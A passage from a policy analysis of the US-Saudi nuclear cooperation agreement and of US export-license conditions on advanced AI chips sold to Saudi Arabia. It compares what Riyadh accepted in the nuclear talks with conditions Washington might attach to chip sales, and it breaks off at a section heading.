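Iran has long objected to restrictions that other countries without nuclear weapons do not face. The Arms Control Association thinks the Saudi agreement will make it harder to persuade Tehran to accept the Additional Protocol, just when the protocol would be especially useful. After the American and Israeli strikes, inspectors are likely to have trouble accounting for all of Iran's nuclear material and would need access to sites Iran has not declared.

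The association also expects trouble over enrichment. Trump has suggested he wants Iran to stop enriching for 15 to 20 years, but Saudi Arabia "may have" enrichment technology after two. That comparison makes the Saudi timetable look faster than it is, because two years is the length of the study, and the governments would then have to agree on a plant and build it. Even so, an Iranian negotiator could point out that the Saudis face no public moratorium.

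Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, calls the American position a stark double standard because Washington bombed Iran to stop it from enriching uranium, then offered Saudi Arabia a route to the same technology. Senator Kennedy also pointed out this irony. Senator Chris Murphy said the agreement could "end up pushing Iran closer to a nuclear weapon".

In 2015 Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and limit its enrichment in return for sanctions relief, even though Saudi Arabia was doing neither. Merkley's office claims that Iran would "undoubtedly" reject any future limit that Saudi Arabia did not also accept, but a good enough offer could again outweigh the complaint about unequal treatment. The offer may have to be more generous this time.

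Before the Saudi agreement, the United States had already made a concession on enrichment in the region. On May 12 of that year, Trump said Iran could enrich uranium after a moratorium. Sokolski warned in *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong* that this would make Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Turkey and Egypt want to make nuclear fuel too. Riyadh could already cite Trump's offer to Tehran, and Tehran can now cite the Saudi terms as well. The Saudi agreement therefore probably weakens American demands more on inspections than on enrichment, because Washington had not previously excused a new partner in the region from the protocol.

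### What a condition outside the text can do

Trump's demand that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel has no legal force under the agreement. He can still act on it, because the agreement only sets a framework and Saudi Arabia will need more American decisions before it benefits much.

| Later step | What Washington decides | Usefulness for demanding recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the agreement into force | When to exchange the diplomatic notes that usually complete the process | High, but only once |
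| Sharing reactor technology | Whether the energy secretary authorizes it | Moderate; a refusal also hurts American companies |
| Exporting reactors and fuel | Whether to license each export | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Enrichment | Whether to consent in writing after the study | High in principle, but Trump has ruled enrichment out |

Nephew reports that the White House says it could still shelve the agreement over the recognition dispute. The Arms Control Association says it is unclear whether or how Washington would insist on recognition at later stages, and Menton also leaves open whether the demand will derail the agreement in practice.

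Trump's two July 23 statements conflict as a bargaining position. Consent to enrichment is the most valuable thing Washington still has to offer Riyadh, and withholding it would do the United States little harm. But if Washington rules out enrichment under any circumstances, Saudi Arabia cannot earn that consent by recognizing Israel. Washington could still block reactor exports, but that would defeat the commercial purpose of the deal. Riyadh has gone without a reactor contract for years and can wait longer than Westinghouse would like.

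Trump's successor, who will probably make the decision on enrichment, could also ignore the demand, because it was made in a social media post. A condition in the agreement or in American law would still apply then.

Keeping the demand out of the text gives Trump an advantage, because he can raise it when he wants something from Riyadh and drop it without renegotiating. The Saudis know this too, and they have already seen him send the agreement to Congress without getting what he asked for.

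### The F-35 sale

The sale of F-35 fighters is a second test of whether Trump will withhold something from Saudi Arabia until it recognizes Israel. He promised the aircraft in November 2025, and the State Department has since approved a $24.3 billion sale, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. Saudi Arabia had not joined the Abraham Accords by early December 2026. In 2020, by contrast, the UAE recognized Israel before the first Trump administration agreed to sell it F-35s.

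The F-35 sale is in one way a clearer test than the nuclear agreement. Supporters of nuclear cooperation can argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy reactors from another country, but only the United States can sell it F-35s. Washington therefore had an unusually strong bargaining position, and it approved the sale anyway.

Even after the approval, Trump could make recognition a condition of delivery. The two governments would still have to conclude a contract, the aircraft would take years to arrive, and the sale may have terms that neither government has made public. But each approval that comes before recognition gives Riyadh more reason to doubt that he is serious about demanding it.

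### What the next Congress could do

Once the agreement takes effect, opponents can no longer use the quick procedure for blocking it. They could still pass a law setting conditions on nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia, as Congress did with China, where the conditions helped delay cooperation for more than a decade. Democratic majorities could send Trump such a bill, but he could veto it while he is in office. If the review had to start again in January, opponents would still need two-thirds of both chambers to block the agreement over his objection.

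Congress has a better chance with spending bills, because a president who vetoes one also loses money for things he wants. It could use one to restore its earlier limit on Export-Import Bank support for nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia. That would not stop the agreement, but it could make American reactors harder to finance. The project is worth tens of billions of dollars, so cheap government credit could matter a great deal to the American bid.

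Committee chairs could also hold hearings on the side letters, the people chosen for the enrichment study and the protection of nuclear sites. Attacks on Saudi infrastructure by Yemen's Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, have made protecting those sites more urgent. Congress can pass a law to stop an arms sale at any time before delivery, so the F-35s will remain open to challenge for years, though here too opponents would have to override a veto while Trump is in office.

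## 2023 to 2026: conditions on AI chip sales to Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia also needs American permission to buy advanced AI chips, but the procedure is much simpler than for reactors. The seller applies for an export license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls sales of sensitive goods. The two governments don't have to sign an agreement first, and Congress doesn't review the license. BIS can attach conditions to the license and doesn't have to publish them.

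### Why the kingdom needs a license

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) widened those controls. Sellers now needed a license to export the chips to many countries from which they might reach China, including Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia came under the rule because it is in group D:4 of the US export regulations, an older list of countries to which Washington restricts missile technology. D:4 is one of the country groups for which chip sales require a license.

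A missile list is a crude way to identify the countries from which chips are most likely to be diverted. Malaysia and Singapore were not on it, and BIS added a license requirement for them only in November 2026, citing the risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The list did, however, give Washington a say over every large purchase by Saudi Arabia.

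### What Washington fears

The longest-standing concern is that chips will be smuggled to China. A single top chip costs nearly $30,000 and is easy to ship, so a buyer in a permitted country can resell it there at a profit. The issue had become prominent by December 2026, as the headline of Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026) shows. Saudi Arabia is a particular concern because it lacks comprehensive export controls of its own, as the State Department acknowledged in its assessment of the nuclear agreement.

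A Chinese company can also use American chips without possessing them, by renting time on them over the internet. An inspector counting the chips in a Riyadh data center would not detect this, because none would be missing.

Theft of model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model, is a different problem. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Elon Musk's company xAI plans to train future versions of its Grok model in Saudi Arabia, according to a Humain announcement carried by TechAfrica News (2025). Thieves would then have a reason to break into a Saudi data center even if they did not want the chips.

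Some Americans also worry that the most powerful computing will move abroad. Gulf states offer land, energy and money, but a foreign government could seize a data center or interfere with it, and an enemy could bomb it, as Iran's 2026 attacks on Saudi sites showed. By contrast, Mohammed Soliman argues in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States must add computing capacity overseas if it wants to outscale China.

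Conditions that address one of these fears may not address another. Audits can catch chip smuggling but not Chinese customers who use the chips remotely, and a ban on Chinese customers does not protect Grok's weights from theft.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited AI chip sales to most of the world. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying places willing to accept security measures. Close allies could buy freely, countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and the many countries in between, including Saudi Arabia, each had a cap.

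BIS measured the cap in total processing performance, or TPP. This multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, does nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP through 2027:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 50{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

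A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company that met published security standards could apply for a separate, much larger allowance. Saudi Arabia would therefore have known in advance what it had to do to get more chips.

The caps never took effect. American companies and foreign partners had protested against the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters were to start complying with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day.

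Saudi Arabia still needed a license because BIS continued to enforce the 2023 requirement for countries on the missile list. The cap no longer applied, and neither did the published route to exceeding it. The diffusion rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

### The May 2025 deals

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. Within days, Humain announced a purchase from Nvidia that would grow over five years to several hundred thousand chips, in data centers drawing up to 500 megawatts. According to Nvidia, the first phase was a supercomputer with 18,000 Blackwell-generation GB300 chips.

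Nvidia needed Commerce's approval to ship chips even after a purchase was announced, and one approval took six months. Meanwhile, Commerce warned buyers against the main Chinese alternative, stating in its May announcement that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls" (Fortune, 2025).

AGSI saw signs of progress that October, when news outlets reported that the US had approved chips for American customers in the UAE, though few details were public. Approval for Saudi Arabia came only with the crown prince's visit in November.

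### The November 2025 partnership and license

On November 18 the two governments signed the AI memorandum, which the White House said was also meant to protect American technology "from foreign influence". When Kelley, a reporter for the technology news site NextGov, asked for further details, the White House said it had none.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership the next day. It covers "the supply of advanced semiconductors" as well as AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment, according to the State Department statement in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The Saudi account, in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025), stressed plans to use the kingdom's land, energy and geography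 to build computing centers for "local, regional and global demand". These centers would have foreign customers, so Washington would have to consider who they are.

Commerce approved the chips the same day. Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, worth about $1 billion according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025).

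The license allowed more than two and a half times the processing performance that the diffusion rule would have let the whole country buy through 2027 without special approval. Each GB300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) score of around 60,000, so 35,000 of them come to 2.1 billion TPP.

### What the license requires

The Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the approvals depend on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests the two sides were still working out the details when Commerce announced the approvals.

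The table sets out how much of the arrangement the statement made public.

| Question | Commerce's answer in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| How many chips may Humain buy? | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Must it report to Washington? | Yes, but no word on what or how often |
| Who checks? | BIS, with no mention of visits or audits |
| Who may rent the chips? | Not addressed |
| How must it protect model weights? | Not addressed |
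| May it use Chinese equipment or staff? | Not addressed |
| What happens if it breaks the terms? | Not addressed |

The lack of a stated penalty matters less than some of the other gaps, because breaking the conditions of an export license is an offense under US law. But nobody outside the negotiations can judge whether the security requirements are "rigorous". They could range from resident American inspectors to an annual form completed by Humain.

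Governments have good reasons to keep some license details secret, such as how Humain guards its buildings and what Nvidia charges. Commerce could publish the general standard without revealing those details, as it has done in a much more sensitive case. In January 2026 it issued a rule allowing some chip sales to China and published the conditions in the Federal Register, so the public knows more about the terms for Chinese buyers than about the terms for Humain. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

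### Huawei and other Chinese suppliers

Commerce did not mention Huawei when it approved Humain's chips. The White House's phrase "foreign influence" might refer to Chinese equipment, investors or engineers, or it might mean nothing very specific. Any Saudi promise about Chinese suppliers may be in the AI memorandum or the license, neither of which is public.

Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Humain's partners as Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI, all of which are American. These choices are consistent with a promise to avoid Huawei, but a company that wanted the best available chips would have made much the same choices without making that promise.

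A promise from Humain, a single state-backed company, would also leave Saudi ministries and telephone companies free to buy from Huawei. It is unknown whether Washington asked the Saudi government for a promise, as it did on nuclear matters.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell how hard the Saudis bargained, or whether Humain refused a condition or accepted one it disliked. In public, officials in Riyadh praised the partnership, and Prince Faisal and Rubio together called it historic.

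### Humain's plan for 600,000 chips

On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The license covers about 6% of that number, so Washington appears to have approved only a small first installment.

The comparison is misleading because the larger plan covers data centers in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that Humain added American sites to its original plan and would buy the chips over three years. Chips that stay in the United States don't need an export license. Humain has not said how it would divide the total between the two countries.

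| Plan or approval | Announced | Chips | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase with Nvidia | May 2025 | 18,000 | Saudi Arabia |
| Humain's three-year plan | November 2025 | Up to 600,000 | Saudi Arabia and the US |
| AWS "AI Zone" | November 2025 | Up to 150,000 | Riyadh |
| US approval for Humain | November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 | Saudi Arabia |
| Expanded plan with Nvidia | October 2026 | About 27,000 | Saudi Arabia |

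Even so, the license falls far short of Humain's plans inside the kingdom. Humain's flagship project with xAI is a data center of at least 500 megawatts. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. At that rate, the site would need about 250,000 chips, and the license would cover 14% of them. Humain's October 2026 plan allots more power to each chip, with 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, the site would hold about 160,000 chips, and the license would cover 22% of them.

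AWS plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. The license requirement depends on where the chips go, so American ownership alone would not exempt them. Commerce named only Humain in its Saudi approval, and it is unclear whether any of the AWS chips would count toward Humain's 35,000.

The Middle East Institute calls the first approval modest but thinks it established the legal mechanism for a much larger expansion. Washington also kept a good deal of control, because Humain needs further approval to buy more chips, and BIS can review how it used the first batch before deciding.

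### Deliveries in 2026

Some advanced American chips have reached the kingdom. In August 2026 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems using AMD's MI355X, a rival to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain therefore already sells computing to customers abroad, though it did not name them. The companies did not say how many chips the systems use.

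In October Humain and Nvidia announced the plan for about 27,000 chips, to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It is unclear whether the 18,000 chips announced in May 2025, which Humain now plans to install with xAI, have arrived, or whether the October plan includes them. If it doesn't, Humain needs about 45,000 Nvidia chips, about 10,000 more than the license allows, and the AMD systems may also count toward that limit.

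No later license for Humain had become public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that none was granted, because BIS does not usually announce licenses. Humain has behaved like a company that expects more chips. In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), and it has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that AWS expected to open its Saudi cloud service before the end of the year.

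The UAE got much better terms in July 2026, when BIS took it off the missile list and let its government agencies and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS cited, among other reasons, the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States, its export control system, and the American export control officer stationed there.

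Companies in the UAE that the exemption does not cover still need a license, and two Emirati AI companies will have to apply to keep their approved status if they have not become American companies by April 6, 2027. The rule covers only the UAE. Saudi Arabia would have trouble making the same case because it has no comparable system of export controls.

### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap in its chip controls on rented computing in two steps in 2026. On May 31, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, it reminded sellers that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license to receive advanced chips, wherever the company is located. A Chinese company therefore could not get around the controls by opening its own data center in Riyadh, but it could still rent computing from Humain.

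The second step, a rule that took effect on November 19, requires exporters to get a license for chips if they know that the data center receiving them will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around its controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

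The threshold is 12 million TPP, which is low:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000} = 200 \text{ GB300s}$$

Humain would therefore exceed the limit if it rented more than about 0.6% of its licensed chips to Chinese companies. Spreading customers across several sites would not avoid the limit, because BIS counts data centers that operate as a linked network together.

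Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies to changes in use. If Humain bought chips for Saudi customers and later rented them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it would need a license at that point, even if the chips had been in the kingdom for years. Data centers that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". There is no public evidence that Humain operates any of these data centers.

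This is the most specific public condition on Saudi chip use, and it applies worldwide, not only to Saudi Arabia. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or a broker elsewhere, and the exporter may honestly not know who the customer is. Enforcement will depend on how well Humain checks its customers, and the rules for those checks may be among the unpublished requirements.

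The rule also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its export controls on model weights. If xAI trains Grok in Saudi Arabia, protection of the weights will depend largely on xAI's security and whatever Commerce has required of Humain.

### The chip bills in Congress

Lawmakers were trying to add chip controls to the annual defense bill as the nuclear review was ending. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, both called for legislation.

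On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defense bill. Negotiators had not released the final text as of December 5, so the terms could still change.

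The AI Overwatch Act, the best known of the three, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would affect Saudi Arabia indirectly by making chips in the kingdom more valuable to smugglers.

The Chip Security Act matters more for Riyadh because it covers exports to every foreign country. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, so that the department could check whether anyone had illegally sent them elsewhere. The mechanism could be hardware, software or physical, and one permitted option is periodic audits where the chips are installed.

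Another option is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Riyadh within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. China is about 3,000 km from Riyadh at its nearest point, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delays. The method also can't detect whether a Chinese customer is using a chip in Riyadh remotely.

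An expert warned Hancock that "Congress has limited direct power here" because the executive branch grants the licenses. This is true of individual licenses for Humain, but Congress can decide what every license must include. The Chip Security Act would replace part of a private arrangement between BIS and Humain with a requirement in law.

### How many conditions, and who should see them?

People who want tighter controls are not satisfied with the bill. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company that knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long to wait for the mechanisms. The criticism of the audits is sound, and Commerce could address it without a change in the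 law by making surprise visits a condition of each license.

Companies that sell and operate chips have mostly sought looser conditions. They helped defeat the diffusion rule, and Morrison Foerster advises data center owners to consider challenging the new threshold and the way BIS adds linked sites together. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The Trump administration has sided with the companies on sales to the Gulf, where it wants partners to build on American technology before China can offer a good substitute.

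Soliman, at the Middle East Institute, wants faster exports under clearer rules. He argues that Commerce should publish its security requirements, on everything from protecting buildings to preventing technology leaks, and set a delivery timetable. An AI chip is most valuable for only a short time before the next generation appears, so a delay of a few months is expensive for the buyer. He also wants a "plug-and-play" framework that other countries could join.

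Publishing the requirements would help his opponents too. Lawmakers could see whether Humain's terms were stricter or weaker than those for Chinese buyers, and outside experts could look for gaps. It would weaken Washington's bargaining position, because every later buyer would ask for the easiest terms on record, but Gulf buyers probably hear about one another's terms anyway.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts while focusing more on compliance and on checking how customers use its chips. That would help because Nvidia knows its customers better than BIS does. But Nvidia earns money from every chip it ships to Humain, which is a reason not to leave the checking to Nvidia.

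## What the nuclear talks suggest about conditions on chips

Few analysts seem to have used the nuclear talks to predict how Saudi Arabia would respond to conditions on AI chips. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) lists many conditions Washington could ask for but doesn't compare chips to reactors or enrichment. The closest argument is in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which criticizes the Biden administration's caps on chip exports. It distinguishes telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" from telling it "you are not allowed to try", and warns that the second breeds resentment. A Saudi official could have objected to the enrichment ban on the same grounds.

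Any lesson from the nuclear talks for chips is therefore an inference, and it rests on how one country behaved in one long negotiation.

### What Riyadh refused and what it accepted

| Nuclear term | What it covers | Saudi answer |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing | The whole country, permanently or for the full term | Refused |
| Additional Protocol | The whole country | Refused |
| Inspections at 24 hours' notice | Covered sites | Accepted |
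| US consent before enrichment | Uranium supplied by the US or produced with its equipment | Accepted |
| Ceilings of 5% and 20% | Enrichment with US technology | Accepted |
| Delay | A two-year study and, reportedly, a ten-year wait | Accepted |
| Preference for approved suppliers | Power reactors and the fuel cycle | Accepted |

Most of the terms Riyadh accepted apply to American goods anywhere in the kingdom, while the two it refused would apply to all of Saudi Arabia, whether or not Americans are involved.

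The pattern has exceptions. The supplier preference covers the whole power program, and the reported ten-year wait would stop Saudi Arabia from enriching with anyone. In 2024 the kingdom also gave up its exemption from the IAEA's ordinary inspections, which cover all its declared nuclear material. Riyadh will apparently accept a nationwide obligation if it is temporary or imposes little burden.

At least three explanations fit this record, and each leads to different expectations about chips. Saudi leaders may object on principle to open-ended obligations that cover the whole country, which is roughly what "sovereignty concerns" implies. They may have been keeping open the option of a weapons program, since the two terms they refused are the ones that would most obstruct a secret one. Or they may have been bargaining, and refused whatever they thought Washington would eventually drop.

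### The prediction for data centers

If the sovereignty explanation is right, Washington should find it easier to get conditions on a particular data center than conditions that are permanent or cover the whole kingdom.

The conditions that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list can be divided the same way. Some concern the chips or the building that houses them. These would have the operator follow the National Security Agency's guidance on securing AI systems, report where the chips are, ask Washington before passing them on, and keep Chinese customers from training advanced models on them. Others go much further and would have Gulf governments limit their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, restrict Huawei's role in 5G networks, stop joint military exercises with China, and support American positions at the United Nations.

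The broader requests would require Riyadh to give up more. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, took part in a $400 million investment in the Chinese AI company Zhipu, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Huawei's cloud business has also been helping the Saudi government build a large data platform. The article describes a complete break with Chinese AI as unrealistic and recommends narrower requests, such as replacing the Chinese cloud services the government uses.

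A little early evidence supports the prediction. Humain received at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That was only about a month after the Commerce Department approved the sale, so Humain probably did not resist the security requirements much. But those requirements are secret and may be mild, and it is not known whether Washington asked for anything broader.

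Conditions on a single company or site are also easier to get around. G42, the Emirati AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance in 2024, which helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Lawfare reports that a new investment vehicle has since taken control of those stakes. The UAE's national security adviser controls both that vehicle and G42. Saudi Arabia could do the same with Humain, just as it could do nuclear work without Americans at a site that isn't covered.

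### One license with five conditions

Suppose Humain applies to buy another 35,000 GB300 chips for one data center in Riyadh, and Washington wants five conditions.

| Condition | Nearest nuclear term | What happened to it | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audits | Inspections of covered sites | Riyadh accepted it | Well, though the auditors might be American officials |
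| Chip location checks | Reports on nuclear imports from the US and their location | Riyadh accepted it | Fairly well, though the checks could be automatic and frequent |
| No Chinese hardware in the facility | Preference for approved suppliers | Riyadh accepted it | Partly, because the public clause bans no one |
| No training of models above a set size | Ceilings on enrichment | Riyadh accepted them for US technology | Poorly, because training may be a main purpose of the site |
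| Recognition of Israel | The same demand | Riyadh did not meet it, and the text omits it | Almost exactly |

Audits should be the easiest of the five to get. The main difference from nuclear inspections is that export control officers work for the US government, while nuclear inspectors work for an international agency to which Saudi Arabia belongs. A private auditing firm might be an acceptable compromise. *America's AI Exports Program*, by the American think tank IFP, also suggests easing such concerns with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. Auditors could then examine the machines without being able to read customers' data.

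Auditors would not have to check every chip. Suppose someone has removed 350 of the 35,000 chips, or 1%. If the auditors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the shipping records and ask to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

This works only if they choose the numbers on the day and give little notice.

Location checks resemble the nuclear reporting rules because both apply to American goods. The New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposes making chip trackers part of the rules between Washington and Abu Dhabi. But Riyadh may worry that a mechanism that locates a chip could also disable it, a concern that does not arise with reports on nuclear imports. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, every country will face similar requirements, so Saudi Arabia could not complain of being singled out.

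Humain could probably accept a ban on Chinese hardware in the same building without much difficulty. TradeArabia reported that its AMD systems already use networking equipment from the American company Cisco. According to the Arms Control Association's *US-Saudi Agreement Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), a confidential side letter reportedly covers the supplier arrangement, so how far the nuclear precedent helps depends on that letter. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want a stricter condition that would require a company receiving many chips to remove all its Chinese technology. Humain might accept that too, but getting the same promise for Saudi ministries and telephone companies would be much harder.

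The training limit is the hardest condition to classify. A limit that applied to one data center would resemble the enrichment ceilings, which Riyadh accepted, while a promise never to train a large model anywhere would resemble the gold standard.

Suppose the limit is $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which the abandoned diffusion rule controlled the weights of some models. Each GB300 can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 35% of that in practice, the 35,000 chips would reach the limit in

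$$\frac{10^{26}}{35{,}000 \times 5\times10^{15} \times 0.35} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 19 days. The limit would therefore rule out something the data center could easily do. It would also affect xAI's plan to train Grok in the kingdom. Washington could exempt American companies, but then the rule would be that foreigners may train large models in Riyadh and Saudis may not, which is very close to the resentment CSIS describes.

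Humain could still train large models at the data centers it plans in the United States. Just Security reports that Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI more than training new models even before the war with Iran. So the limit might make little practical difference to the kingdom, but Riyadh might still refuse it.

A limit on model size would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can measure enrichment from a few particles of uranium, but they cannot tell how large a model is by looking at the chips. They would need the operator's records, and the operator could divide the work among several sites.

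Limiting the number of chips would serve much of the same purpose and be easier to check. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. They thought a Saudi or Emirati company with more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents would be on its way to building data centers on the scale of those run by the leading AI companies. 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s in 8-bit speed, which is less than a quarter of 400,000.

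Recognition of Israel is the least promising of the five conditions, and the only one unrelated to chips. Only the Saudi government can meet it, so Washington would have to withhold Humain's license until the government acted. Saudi Arabia seems unlikely to recognize Israel for the chance to buy about $1 billion of chips, because in 2024 it was unwilling to do so on terms Israel would accept even in exchange for an American defense treaty, which it wanted most.

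Kazakhstan agreed to build a data center with Nvidia chips when it joined the Abraham Accords, according to Ynet's *Trump approves sale of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and UAE*. This recent case looks more encouraging for Washington, but joining required little of Kazakhstan, which had already had diplomatic relations with Israel for more than thirty years.

### Why Washington might get more on chips

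There are good reasons to think that the nuclear record makes Washington's position on chips look weaker than it is.

One difference between the nuclear and chip cases is legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Saudi Arabia a respectable argument for enrichment, but no treaty gives any country a right to buy advanced chips. Riyadh can object that a condition on chip sales is unfair, but not that it requires giving up a recognized right.

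Chips also don't offer the same military option, because a country can make bomb material with an enrichment plant but not with processors. If Riyadh refused the nuclear terms because it was hedging against Iran, it has much less reason to refuse similar terms for chips, even nationwide ones. Chips do have some use in nuclear weapons work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, runs its simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. That is not many more than Humain's license allows, although the two kinds of chip are built for different work. But simulations would be of limited use to a country with no bomb material, and the kingdom could rent computing power elsewhere.

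American companies have less competition in chips than in reactors. Four foreign companies were bidding to build the Saudi reactors, and the NUS Middle East Institute's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* suggests that Chinese interest may have pushed Washington to make an exception for Riyadh. Lawfare wrote after the May 2025 deals that only the United States could supply top chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limited what Chinese companies could produce. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's chips still had no clear alternative for training new models, but did have alternatives for running existing ones. Washington therefore has somewhat less leverage if Saudi Arabia mainly wants to use models that others have trained.

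Buyers also have to keep buying AI chips, which last only three to five years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of refusing future licenses Washington's strongest tool. If chips last four years, Humain would have to replace nearly 9,000 a year to keep 35,000 running, and it wants far more than 35,000. A reactor, by contrast, runs for decades, and though it regularly needs new fuel, several countries sell fuel.

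This would also have made the threat of delay more effective. Saudi Arabia could wait more than a decade for a nuclear agreement because it had no urgent need for a reactor, but a company that waits even two years for chips falls a generation behind.

The most important difference may be that Washington can change chip export rules without Saudi agreement, whereas the nuclear agreement required a Saudi signature. AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the administration imposed its November 2026 limits on remote access by issuing a rule. The administration also began requiring licenses for chip exports to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). Exporters must comply even if the buyer's government objects, so Saudi Arabia can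 decline to buy the chips but can't block a rule by withholding its signature.

Washington places its conditions on companies even when the chips are going to China. A January rule (Federal Register 2026) requires sellers to certify, among other things, that a sale will not delay orders from American customers, but it requires no promises from China's government. Washington could avoid many Saudi objections about sovereignty by placing its conditions on Nvidia and Humain instead of asking the kingdom for commitments.

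### Why it might not

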